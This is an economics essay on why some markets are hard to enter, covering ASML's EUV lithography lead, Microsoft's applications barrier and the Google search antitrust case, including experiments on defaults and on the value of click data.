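Then someone has to make everything work together. An EUV machine weighs about 180 metric tons, has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and reportedly cost $350 million in 2023. ASML makes only about 15 percent of it, but a newcomer could not count on buying the rest, because the suppliers of the hardest parts have worked with ASML for many years, and ASML owns some of them. The newcomer would also need chipmakers to test an inferior machine for years, as they did for Nikon, and chipmakers that can buy from ASML have little reason to do this.

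The Dutch government blocks ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to Chinese chipmakers on national security grounds, so China has started to build its own. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that in 2025 a government-backed team in Shenzhen was testing a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from second-hand machines. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

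In October 2026 a Chinese start-up exhibited a separate light source of about 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts it three to five years from commercial use and says ASML needed well over 150 watts for high-volume production. A state willing to lose money can attempt what Nikon and Canon gave up, but it still needs a long time. If the Shenzhen team meets the 2030 date, China will have its first working chips about 11 years after ASML's customers began selling theirs.

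### PC operating systems

Apple's Macintosh, which had windows, icons and a mouse, went on sale in 1984, almost two years before the first version of Windows. Yet by the late 1990s Windows had more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs.

When the US government sued Microsoft for abusing this position, the trial court examined why rivals couldn't enter the market. Its findings of fact, which appear in the Department of Justice's *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006), describe a network effect that works through other companies' products. People choose an operating system for the programs it runs. Programs are expensive to write but cost almost nothing to copy, so developers write first for the system with the most users, and their programs then attract more users to it. The court counted more than 70,000 programs for Windows and called this obstacle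 the applications barrier to entry.

A new operating system could have attracted both users and developers if enough of them had moved together, but each developer preferred to wait for the others. The only incentive to go early was that the first word processor on a new system would have no competition there. Once each main category of software had a program, that incentive was gone, and the system could stall with too few programs.

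IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to overcome this barrier by persuading developers to support OS/2 Warp, which it introduced in late 1994. At its peak, OS/2 had about 2,500 programs and 10 percent of the market, and IBM stopped trying to win developers over in 1996. It had also tried to make Windows programs run on OS/2 by copying the thousands of software interfaces they relied on, but Microsoft kept adding more. In 1995, IBM calculated that its own PC division would lose 70 to 90 percent of its sales if it didn't install Windows 95.

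Microsoft had never faced such a barrier, because no single competitor dominated the market when Microsoft built up its stock of programs. It protected that stock by making each new version of Windows run the old programs and by spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to keep developers interested.

The Cato Institute, which opposed the case, argued that the barrier was much smaller than the court believed. After excluding duplicates and programs for other systems, it counted no more than 1,300 Windows desktop programs on sale at Amazon, plus games and educational titles. The objection weakens the 70,000 figure, but it doesn't explain why IBM couldn't attract enough developers despite its money and reputation. In 2001, an appeals court upheld the finding of monopoly power.

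### When the product changes

Phones removed most of this protection. Desktop programs were designed for an Intel-compatible processor, a large screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Phones had a different kind of processor, so they couldn't run those programs, and few people would have wanted to use them on a small touchscreen anyway. Microsoft had sold phone software for several years before the iPhone appeared in 2007, but its desktop programs, whether there were 70,000 or 1,300, gave it almost no advantage there.

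By the time Microsoft introduced a redesigned phone operating system in 2010, Apple's store offered roughly 300,000 programs and Google's Android was growing fast. The applications barrier now worked against Microsoft, because developers didn't want to write for a system with few users and users didn't want a phone with few programs. Microsoft offered developers money, as IBM had, and bought Nokia's phone business. It ended support for its last phone system around the start of 2020. Microsoft kept its original market, since Windows still runs on most PCs, but other companies took the larger phone market.

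Other long-lived leaders have had similar trouble. Kodak led the camera market in 1923 and 1983, but filed for bankruptcy in 2012 after photography went digital. Golder and Tellis point out that new leaders emerged in soft drinks as popular taste moved from lemon to ginger ale and then to cola. But leaders can survive big changes. Gillette stayed ahead in razors by repeatedly introducing products that took sales from its older ones, and ASML was already a leading seller of lithography machines when it moved to extreme-ultraviolet light.

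People may also judge whether a product category has changed by whether the leader lost. If ASML had lost its lead to a newcomer, people would probably describe EUV machines as a new category rather than the next generation of an old one. A better test is to identify what protects a leader and ask whether it will still be useful for the new product. Windows' lead depended on a stock of programs that phones couldn't run, whereas ASML could still use its partnership with Zeiss, its customers and its experience of building precise machines when it moved to EUV.

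Search, lithography and operating systems are famous because entry was so hard. They can show how a late entrant came to lead and what kept others out, but not how often this happens. Golder and Tellis's 36 categories are better evidence on frequency, though most are household goods and none is a product that helps to build its own successor. Together, the evidence suggests that the company that ends up with a lasting lead often wasn't the first, and that its lead is least secure when customers move to a product that makes its main advantage irrelevant.

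## Why is general search hard to enter?

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had broken antitrust law to protect its monopoly in general search. The ruling followed a nine-week trial at which executives from Google, Apple and Microsoft testified. The court's 286-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) is one of the fullest public accounts of what a search engine costs, how it improves and what Google paid other companies to use its search engine.

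### How a search engine works

A search engine first has to copy the web. A program called a crawler visits known pages, follows their links to other pages, and continues from there. It has to keep revisiting pages because they change. The engine then sorts the copies into an index, much as the index of a book lists subjects with their page numbers. If a page isn't in the index, it can't appear in the results.

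When someone types a query, Google corrects the spelling, adds synonyms and tries to work out what the person means. It then picks tens of thousands of pages from the hundreds of billions in its index, narrows them to several hundred and scores those in detail to decide which ten or so to put first.

A search engine can't reliably judge a page's quality from its words, so it also learns from clicks. If most people who search for "remove red wine stain" skip the top result, click on the third and don't return to the results, the third page probably answered their question, and the engine can move it up for the next person. Navboost, the Google system that stores such clicks, uses 13 months of them. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many.

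The difference is greatest for rare queries. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, compared 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing. Of these, 93 percent appeared only on Google and about 5 percent only on Bing, and an engine that has never received a query has no clicks on it to learn from.

About four in five Google queries show no sign that the person wants to buy anything, and Google earns nothing from them directly. For the rest, it auctions advertising space just before the results appear. It scores each ad by roughly multiplying the advertiser's bid by the chance that the user will click. Suppose a florist bids $4 per click and has a 5 percent chance of a click, while a supermarket bids $3 and has a 10 percent chance. Their scores are 20 cents and 30 cents, so the supermarket wins. In a simple version of the auction, it pays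 just over $2, the lowest bid that would still have won, and only if the user clicks.

If a supermarket is the only bidder for a search ad, it pays just the minimum price that Google sets, but a competing bid from a florist can raise that price. An engine with more advertisers therefore earns more from the same query, and advertisers go where people search. A Booking.com executive testified that the company would gladly spend far more on Bing if the demand were there.

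Each step needs heavy spending before the first user arrives, and each works better with more users:

| Step | Cost that a small engine also faces | What more users improve |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Copying much of the web and revisiting it | Knowing which sites are popular and how often to revisit them |
| Indexing | Storing and sorting the copies | Knowing which pages people need and which must be fresh |
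| Retrieval | Software that interprets queries | Recognizing misspellings and synonyms |
| Ranking | Engineers, and computing power to train ranking systems | Clicks to learn from, especially on rare queries |
| Advertising | The auction and the tools advertisers use | More bidders and better predictions of clicks |

### How Google overtook AltaVista and Yahoo

Google faced the same steps when it started, but each was much smaller. Digital Equipment, a minicomputer company, had launched AltaVista in 1995, and Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users by 1998. That year, Larry Page and Sergey Brin left Stanford to build Google in a rented garage.

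AltaVista ranked pages largely by the words on them, so website owners could raise their rankings by repeating popular words. Google's method, PageRank, also treated each link to a page as a recommendation, and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. The links were on the open web, so Google could use them before it had many users. Yahoo, which began as a hand-compiled directory, bought search results from Google between 2000 and 2004. By 2009 Yahoo had stopped crawling the web and agreed to take its results from Microsoft.

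At trial, Google cited its victory over Yahoo as evidence that newcomers can win. Judge Mehta thought this had no bearing on today's market. The web has grown enormously, and a company now needs hundreds of millions of dollars to start a search engine and billions to win a meaningful share of the market. A newcomer can still read every link on the web, but Google keeps what it has learned from users' clicks on its own computers.

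Most people searching on a phone type into a box that came with the device, and Google was paying Apple to be the default search engine before the iPhone existed.

Google's share of US queries rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was 95 percent. Bing's share was about 6 percent overall and 1 percent on mobile. Google received nine times as many queries each day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile.

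### What a rival would cost

In late 2020 Google estimated what Apple would have to spend to compete with it in search. Reproducing all of Google's search infrastructure would cost about $20 billion. If Apple needed only half of that infrastructure, it would spend $10 billion upfront and another $4 billion a year. Even if Apple spent only a third as much as Google on engineering and product management, that would add $7 billion a year, more than 40 percent of Apple's total research and development spending in 2019. Apple's own estimate was lower, at $6 billion a year on top of its existing spending on search.

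Selling ads adds to the cost of running a search engine. In 2020 Google spent $8.4 billion on running its search engine and $11.1 billion on its search advertising business. Bing's search ad revenue that year was $7.7 billion, so Bing would have lost money if Microsoft had matched Google's spending on the engine alone.

General search looks like the pattern John Sutton found in breakfast cereal, where the leading firms' fixed spending rises with the size of the market. Google can spread the cost of a better ranking system over many more queries than Bing can. If two engines each spend $8 billion and one answers 16 times as many queries, roughly the ratio between Google and Bing in the United States, the larger engine spends a sixteenth as much per query.

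John Giannandrea, who ran Google Search before moving to Apple in 2018, wrote that nobody had produced a better search engine because venture capitalists wouldn't fund one, even though the business was lucrative. But the cost of building one can't be what stopped Apple, which had the money, the engineers and the beginnings of its own index.

### Paying for the default

Apple's first search agreement with Google, in 2002, included no share of revenue and left Apple free to offer other engines. In 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it in Safari, Apple's browser, and offered Apple $10 million plus half of the advertising revenue to make Google the default. The companies extended the arrangement to the iPhone in 2007.

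By 2022 Google was paying Apple an estimated $20 billion a year. According to slides that the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) prepared for the trial, Apple received 36 percent of the net advertising revenue Google earned under their agreement. In 2021 Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion, almost four times its other search costs combined.

Google gives manufacturers of phones that run its Android system its app store, the Play Store, for free, but only if they also install ten other Google apps and put its search box on the home screen. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that an Android phone without the Play Store "is a brick." Manufacturers could legally add a second search box, but they avoid doing so because it would clutter their phones. Even Microsoft left Bing's search box off its own Android phone, the Duo. Under separate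 agreements, Google gave manufacturers and carriers a share of its revenue for not installing a rival search engine.

According to the district court, half of all US queries went through defaults that these contracts secured. Apple accounted for 28 percentage points, Android for 19 and other browsers for 2. Another 20 percent went through copies of Chrome, Google's browser, that people had downloaded themselves.

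### Bing, DuckDuckGo and Neeva

Microsoft has run its own search engine since 2005 and has invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, but Bing's share has never exceeded 12 percent. Bing's results are about as good as Google's on desktop computers, where it is the default in Microsoft's browser, but worse on phones. Microsoft recognized late that people would search on phones, and Mehta did not blame Google's contracts for that mistake. But when Microsoft tried to catch up, it couldn't get the default placements that would have brought it mobile queries. Nadella said Microsoft would invest more if it had some mobile share.

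DuckDuckGo, founded in 2008, avoids most of the expense by taking its web results and ads from Microsoft. It competes on privacy, so it doesn't link a user's searches together, which limits what it can learn from them. After 12 years it had 2.1 percent of US queries. It asked Apple to make it the default for private browsing, but Apple's executives never seriously considered this, partly because they saw DuckDuckGo as adding little to Microsoft's search engine.

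Neeva had much better technology than a typical start-up. Its founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had been a senior executive at Google. By 2022, Neeva answered about 60 percent of queries with its own systems and sent the rest to Bing. It used machine learning for tasks such as spelling correction, for which Google had relied on user data. Neeva sold subscriptions and showed no ads, and it closed in 2023. Ramaswamy said that too few people had got into the habit of using it, and that it couldn't even get onto the list of alternative engines in the major browsers.

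Google blamed Neeva's failure on its subscriptions, which very likely mattered because the leading product was free. Judge Mehta accepted this as only part of the explanation. Neeva's short history suggests that a small, expert team can build much of a search engine for far less than Google estimated Apple would have to spend, though Neeva had more trouble attracting users.

### From defaults to revenue and back

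Mehta described a cycle in which money and distribution reinforce the data feedback loop. Default placements bring Google queries, which it uses along with clicks to improve its results. Better results attract more users, whose clicks also help Google choose ads. More users and better-chosen ads attract advertisers, whose bids raise revenue, and Google uses part of that revenue to pay for the default placements.

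Microsoft's attempt to win over Apple in 2015 shows how the loop works against a rival. Microsoft offered Apple 90 percent of Bing's revenue from Apple's users, which it valued at a little under $20 billion over five years. It later offered 100 percent, and also offered to sell Bing to Apple. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same five years.

Google calculated that Microsoft would have to pay Apple 122 percent of Bing's revenue to match the 33.75 percent that Google was then paying. This implies that Bing would have earned only about 28 cents from Apple's users for every dollar that Google earned. Google could therefore keep about two-thirds of its revenue from those users and still pay Apple more than Microsoft could by handing over all of Bing's.

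The link from data to quality may be the weakest part of the loop, because an engine may need far less data than Google has. Google's older ranking systems learned from up to a trillion examples of user behavior, while some newer ones need about a billion. Bing also came close to Google's quality on desktop with a small fraction of its queries. Mehta attributed Bing's quality there to the searches it gets as the default on Windows. He also noted that Google still pays to store enormous amounts of data, which it presumably wouldn't do if the data were useless. The court accepted that extra data bring diminishing returns, but found that no one had shown where those returns become too small to matter.

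### Google's defense

Google appealed in January 2026. Mulholland (2026) argued for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had testified that they chose it for its quality.

In a brief in May, Google's lawyers argued that Google won through innovation, investment and hard work, according to passages in MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*. They said Google didn't prevent rivals from making a better offer and that Apple was free to promote other engines. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, they also argued that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" Google because it gave users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most advertising revenue.

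In the brief, Google also argues that no evidence shows its "customers" would have chosen a rival without the contracts. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling* takes "customers" to mean partners such as Apple and Mozilla. Google makes a similar point about people who search. On Windows computers, where Bing is the default, about 80 percent of searches still go to Google.

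Mehta agreed with many of these facts. In his ruling, he called Google the best search engine and accepted that its partners value its quality. Both he and Google cite the testimony of Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who negotiated with Microsoft, that no price would have persuaded Apple to switch to Bing. Google says this shows that it won on merit, while Mehta concluded from it that Google has no real competitor for the contracts.

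Google paid Apple $20 billion a year to be the default search engine, which is odd if Apple would have chosen Google anyway. Ramaswamy argued that the payments give everyone a strong reason to do nothing and so "freeze the ecosystem in place." But Apple also has bargaining power, because it controls access to hundreds of millions of people, and Nadella suspected that it used Bing to raise the price Google paid. Google might have to pay a lot for the default even if nobody wanted Bing. However, in 2020 Google expected to lose 60 to 80 percent of its queries on iPhones and iPads if it lost the default there. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that users would simply go back to Google.

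The appeal is still open. *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (Perlman, 2026) reported in July that the government had asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling. Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

### What the contracts added

Most of the barriers would exist even if Google had never signed a contract. A newcomer would still have to copy and index the web, rank pages without years of click data, and find advertisers for a small audience. It would also have to overcome Google's brand. People use the name as a verb, and "google.com" is one of the most common searches even on Bing.

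Defaults are also partly a result of product design. Apple and Mozilla chose to ship their browsers with one preset search engine, so some company's engine had to be the default. Google also sets the default in its own browser, Chrome. Without any payments, Apple might well have picked Google for its quality, and a rival would have had the same trouble changing people's habits.

Google's contracts mainly made it harder for a rival to start small. In 2009 and again in 2012, Apple asked for the freedom to use other search engines while keeping its share of Google's revenue. Apple could then have tried Yahoo or Bing in one country or on one type of device, and the rival could have used the queries it gathered to improve. Google refused both times. The 2016 agreement also barred either side from ending it early, so a better engine might have had to wait years for a chance to bid. A later court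 order banned such exclusive terms.

Google's payments also gave Apple a reason not to become a rival. In 2018 Apple calculated that launching its own engine would lose it more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years, even if it kept 80 percent of the queries. This fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a monopolist will pay to keep a rival out. But Apple had other reasons to stay out, since its engine might have been worse than Google's and hurt iPhone sales, and building it would have taken engineers away from other work.

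Another contract term was less clearly a barrier. Safari sometimes suggests a website while a person is still typing, which lets the person skip Google. To limit these suggestions, Google insisted in 2016 that Apple keep its use of the Google default "substantially similar" to what it had been. Giannandrea testified that the agreement hadn't restricted what Apple could do with them, and Mehta found this part of the government's case weaker.

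Mehta had to find only that the contracts were reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly, as the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024) explains. He didn't have to decide how much of Google's share they had produced, so Google could have broken the law even if it would have kept most of its users without them. In a 2008 case, the same appeals court that is now considering Google's appeal required proof that the outcome would have been different without the misconduct. Google's argument that its partners would have chosen it anyway is much stronger under that test.

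## How much of Google's share comes from data, defaults, habit or quality?

Google's market share has several plausible causes that usually occur together. People who get Google by default also become used to it, and their searches help Google improve. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied US desktop users in the spring of 2024. They recruited people from Prolific, an online panel whose members take surveys for money, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Everyone used Google or Bing, in either Google's Chrome browser or Microsoft's Edge. The analysis excluded people who rarely searched, had no consistent search engine or dropped out early. Of the 1,461 who remained, about 96 percent were Google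 users.

### Paying people to try Bing

The researchers assigned the Google users at random to a control group or one of three treatments.

| Group | What the researchers did | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 52 | Bing stayed at about 1 percent of searches |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 149 | 1.2 percent moved to Bing |
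| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 136 | Among those who switched, Bing's share was still 46 percent after two months |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | 1,059 | Of those who switched for $10, 33 percent kept Bing |

Of the 149 Google users who had to choose a search engine, all but about two (1.2 percent) chose Google, so the trouble of changing a setting can't be what keeps most of them there. Bing users switched more often, with 14 percent moving to Google when asked to choose, but that group had only 32 people.

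Two weeks of using Bing made much more difference. By the end of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of searches in the switch bonus group, even counting people who had refused the money, but only 2.5 percent in the active choice group. Both groups got the same help choosing a default, and the main difference was that many people in the bonus group had tried Bing. Asked why they stayed with Bing, 66 percent of those who did said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. People could give both answers, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate learning about quality from forming a habit.

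Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31 percent. Offering $10 raised it to 64 percent, and $25 raised it only to 74 percent. Many people hardly cared which engine they used, but about a quarter wouldn't give up Google for two weeks even for $25.

In the default change group, 81 percent accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days. Among those who switched, Bing's share had fallen to 66 percent after one week and 60 percent after two weeks. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38 percent said they wanted to, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

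The researchers also tested how much people cared about good results. For half of the people offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's links, so the best ones came last. Clicks on the top link fell from about 24 percent of searches to 8 percent, and people rated Bing lower. Bing's later share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Google's internal experiments, which the district court cited, also suggested that Google could make its results much worse without losing much revenue.

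The ratings also showed that Google users, before trying Bing, expected its links to be almost as bad as the reversed ones turned out to be. Schmalensee's theory of pioneering brands depends on this sort of doubt about an untried product. Here the doubt protects Google, even though it wasn't the pioneer, because Google is the engine people know.

### From the experiment to market shares

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of search engine choice. In the model, a Chrome user switches to Bing only if they consider the choice and believe Bing is better by enough to justify the trouble of switching. Bing's share among Chrome users is therefore (1 − φ) × S, where φ is the fraction who never consider the choice and S is the fraction of the others who would choose Bing.

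"Sources of Market Power in Web Search" estimates that the effort of switching search engines is equivalent to less than one cent per two weeks, but that 34 percent of users don't pay attention to which search engine they use. Bing's share is about 3 percent among Chrome users who haven't tried it and 18 percent among those who have.

Of every 100 Chrome users, about one uses Bing today. If a screen made them all choose a search engine, about three would pick Bing. If they all had experience with Bing but saw no screen, about 12 (0.66 × 18) would use it. With both the experience and the screen, 18 would. Removing both obstacles adds more users than the two separate gains combined, because each obstacle limits the gain from removing the other.

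The researchers then added Edge users in proportion to their numbers and simulated several changes to the US desktop market. They measured users' gains and losses by how much money people would accept to use the other engine.

| Change | Google's share | Effect per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | None |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 gain |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are, but defaults stay | 79.7% | $0.32 gain |
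| Everyone knows this and makes an active choice at no cost | 75.8% | $5.92 gain |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | 50.1% | $72.93 loss |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users must choose | 74.1% | $0.06 gain |

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimate that removing every obstacle on the user's side would raise Bing's market share from 11 to 24 percent (26 percent in an earlier version of the paper). Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, because most people prefer it even after trying Bing.

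Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points to its share, mostly because many users don't pay attention to the choice. Of 100 Chrome users, the 34 who never think about it would stay with Bing, and about 12 of the other 66 would prefer Bing. The average loss, estimated at $73 a year, is so large because some of those 34 strongly prefer Google. The exact figure is uncertain, however, because the researchers offered nobody more than $25 and therefore capped the value of each person's preference at that amount per two weeks. With a $50 cap, the estimated loss rises to about $110 a year.

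A delayed choice screen would avoid most of this harm. People would use Bing for two weeks and then have to choose a search engine. This would lower Google's share by about 15 percentage points and leave users slightly better off on average. The calculation assumes that people start again with a new browser about every six years, so two weeks with a search engine they like less matter little. The researchers acknowledge that such a rule would be difficult to implement.

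Defaults don't always favor Google. Most of the $5.92 gain in the table would go to Edge users, because many of them prefer Google but have never changed the default from Bing. If every desktop user had to choose an engine without first trying the other one, Google's share would rise slightly, to 89.1 percent. Hovenkamp (2024) argues on theoretical grounds in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* that a dominant firm's defaults usually harm consumers and discourage rivals from investing when they cover a large share of users, but that a smaller firm's defaults can encourage entry. A rule that abolished all defaults could therefore remove one of the few ways a smaller engine gets users.

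### Choice screens in Europe

After a 2018 EU antitrust decision, Google began showing people with new Android phones in Europe a choice screen that asks them to pick a search engine. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2025), by Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo, found only a small effect, according to Allcott and colleagues. In an article for ProMarket, the experimenters put Google's loss from the European screens at less than 2 percentage points.

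This is useful support because the European screens were on phones, while the experiment covered only desktops. In both cases, people chose between an engine they knew and others that most had hardly used. Years of using the default may have shaped their choices, so the weak effect of a choice screen is poor evidence that defaults don't matter.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The 76 percent share that Google keeps without frictions may reflect more than its quality. The participants had used Google for years and Bing for two weeks at most. If people need longer than that to learn what Bing is like, the simulated effects of trying it become larger. Google's quality may also partly result from the users and revenue that its defaults brought in earlier, an effect that a two-month experiment on today's search engines can't remove.

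The simulation also leaves out phones, where switching may be harder. It estimates that Google would lose about 45 percent of its Chrome users if Bing became the default, less than the 60 to 80 percent of queries that Google expected to lose on iPhones and iPads.

The participants were also younger, richer and better educated than US adults overall. The researchers reached similar conclusions after adjusting for age, income and education, but they couldn't adjust for every difference. For example, people who answer surveys for a few dollars may be unusually willing to switch search engines for $10.

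Three of the five researchers, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, had worked at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow had consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft also supplied the Bing data described below but had no right to review the paper, according to the ProMarket article. The researchers registered their analysis plan for the main experimental results before collecting any data, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient method afterwards.

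### What Google's data would do for Bing

The court treated Google's larger supply of queries and clicks as a major barrier to rivals. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate how much that supply helps. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

The researchers took 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year and followed each for a year as searches accumulated. Comparing popular queries with rare ones would have been misleading, because many popular queries, such as "facebook.com," are easy to answer. But the mix of people searching can change over a year. The first people to search for a news event, for example, may click more than those who later just want to check the date. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at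 the top.

Quality, measured by click-through rate, rose with data, but more and more slowly. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same amount, about 0.6 percentage points at Bing's present size. The researchers assumed Google had a little over four times as many searches as Bing. With that much data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

The result depends on that ratio. With a ratio of about 16, as in the court's figures for all US devices, the same formula gives about 26 percent. The gain would double but still be modest.

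In the simulation, giving Bing all of Google's click data leaves Google's share at 88.9 percent. Bing's results improve only a little, most Google users never find out, and those who find out hardly respond. Even under the strongest response to quality that the experiment allows, sharing data lowers Google's share much less than removing the obstacles on the user's side.

The researchers call this part more speculative than the rest of their work. They assume that extra data improve a query's results only by changing which pages Bing ranks highest, and that the pattern for new queries also holds for old and very popular ones. They also leave out other benefits of size, such as spreading the cost of an index over more users.

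### Other estimates of the value of data

Earlier measurements of the same curve gave fairly similar results. He, Kannan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, studied new queries on two large search engines for *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017). Click-through rates rose by about 2 percentage points over a query's first 1,000 clicks. New web pages couldn't explain the improvement, because about 98 percent of clicks went to pages already in the engine's index.

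Allcott and colleagues compared their curve with this one. Between 300 and 1,900 searches, they estimated a gain of 1.5 points, while the earlier study found about 2. They made the same comparison with *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023), which used records from Yahoo. Between one search and 5,000, Allcott and colleagues estimated a gain of 6.1 points, while the Yahoo data showed 3 to 5. Their estimate is lower in one comparison and higher in the other, so the way they measured the curve doesn't seem to explain why they found a small benefit.

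People can disagree about whether two percentage points is a lot. Di He and colleagues gave a hypothetical example in which established engines satisfy 70 percent of rare queries and a newcomer could immediately satisfy 60 percent. Two or three points would then be 20 to 30 percent of that 10-point gap. But they thought a major improvement in the algorithm could outweigh a larger incumbent's data advantage.

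Counting searches may also understate Google's advantage. Schäfer and Sapi found that when Yahoo had more data on each user, it learned more efficiently from users as a whole. A company that handles more of each person's searches may therefore learn more from each query than a rival that handles fewer.

Other researchers found no benefit from keeping data longer. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it stored personal search records from 13 months to 3 in 2008, and Bing went from 18 months to 6 in 2010. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found no measurable change in how often British users then went on to another search page, as they might after a poor result.

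This evidence about scale is weaker than it first appears, because the new policies mainly made old records anonymous by removing users' IP addresses, and the search engines may have kept their counts of which links people clicked. They also still had several months of recent data. Yahoo extended its retention period to 18 months in 2011, saying it needed more data to personalize its services and keep up with competitors. Tucker had received funding from Google for other research.

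*Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) describes an experiment in China that tested how losing the market leader's help affects a smaller company. The researchers worked with a company whose app suggests searches as people type, combining its own suggestions with some from the leading search engine. For 108 days, they removed the leader's suggestions for a random subset of 2.3 million users.

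Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent on average. The loss shrank from 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks to about 4 percent by the end, apparently because the company collected more data of its own once it stopped relying on the leader. A three-week test would have made the leader's help look twice as valuable. A 10 percent fall in clicks on suggestions reduced clicks on the top search result by only 1.85 percent.

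### Do rare queries explain the disagreement?

The strongest evidence that data matter comes from Cliqz, a much smaller search engine based in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same queries using different amounts of its click data, from 0.1 to 100 percent. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues had people rate the results for 493 of these queries without knowing which search engine they came from.

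For popular queries, Cliqz needed only about a fifth of its data to reach its best quality, and raters liked its results about as much as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Rare queries made up 74 percent of searches in the Cliqz data. The researchers concluded that small search engines need access to the leader's data to compete, but that access alone probably wouldn't be enough. The experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google, and Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

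The 74 percent figure needs some care, because a query that is rare on a small search engine may be common on a large one. Cliqz's users typed the average query in this group about once a week. On Bing, queries with fewer than 100 searches in a year accounted for about 39 percent of searches. A search engine can also learn from similar queries. As He and colleagues point out, an engine that has never received "Pasadena Ethiopian restaurant" can use its information about Pasadena, Ethiopian food and restaurants. They grouped 1.1 billion differently worded queries by what people seemed to want and found only about 118 million groups.

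Rare queries therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the small gain that Allcott and colleagues estimate for Bing already includes its rare queries. A larger part comes from how much data each company starts with. The paper's formula gives a click-through rate of about 18 percent for a search engine with almost no data on a query, 23.5 percent for Bing, and 24.8 percent for Bing with Google's data, so Bing's own data already gives it about four-fifths of the benefit of having Google's. An engine with a hundredth of Bing's data would have a rate of roughly 20 percent, although this extrapolates the formula a long way.

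A lack of data can thus be a serious problem for a newcomer such as Cliqz but explain little of the gap between Google and Bing on desktop computers. The court's view of scale fits newcomers well, and it may also fit Bing on phones, where Bing gets far fewer queries and is much further behind Google.

Judge Mehta described a loop in which better results bring more users. The experiment is harder to reconcile with this part of the court's account, because even badly ordered results drove few people away from Bing. Perhaps people judge a search engine by a few memorable failures, which an average would hide. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't see what participants searched for. They did find that people who later went back to Google had clicked on Bing's results in their first days about as often as people who stayed with Bing.

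## Can courts or a new technology open the search market?

In September 2025, thirteen months after ruling that Google had broken the law, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia chose remedies that fell between the two sides' proposals. The government wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying to be the default search engine, while Google offered to give up exclusive contracts and little else. The final judgment followed in December, as Sharma notes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (2026), and lasts six years.

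### What Google has to do

Google can no longer pay a company to distribute only its search engine, or make the Play Store conditional on installing Google's search box. Motorola, for example, can now put Bing's search box on one phone without losing its share of Google's revenue from another. Apple can choose a different engine for Macs or for private browsing. Google refused it similar freedom in 2009 and 2012. These rules, which also cover Chrome and Google's AI chatbot, Gemini, should make it easier for a rival to start small.

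Google also can't make its payments depend on a partner keeping Google's search engine in place for more than a year. A rival with a better engine can therefore bid every year instead of waiting for a long contract to run out. But Google can bid again too, so Sharma expects the contract rules to achieve little. The figures from 2015 support this view, because a company that earns 28 cents for every dollar Google earns from the same users will lose the auction whether it is held every year or every five years.

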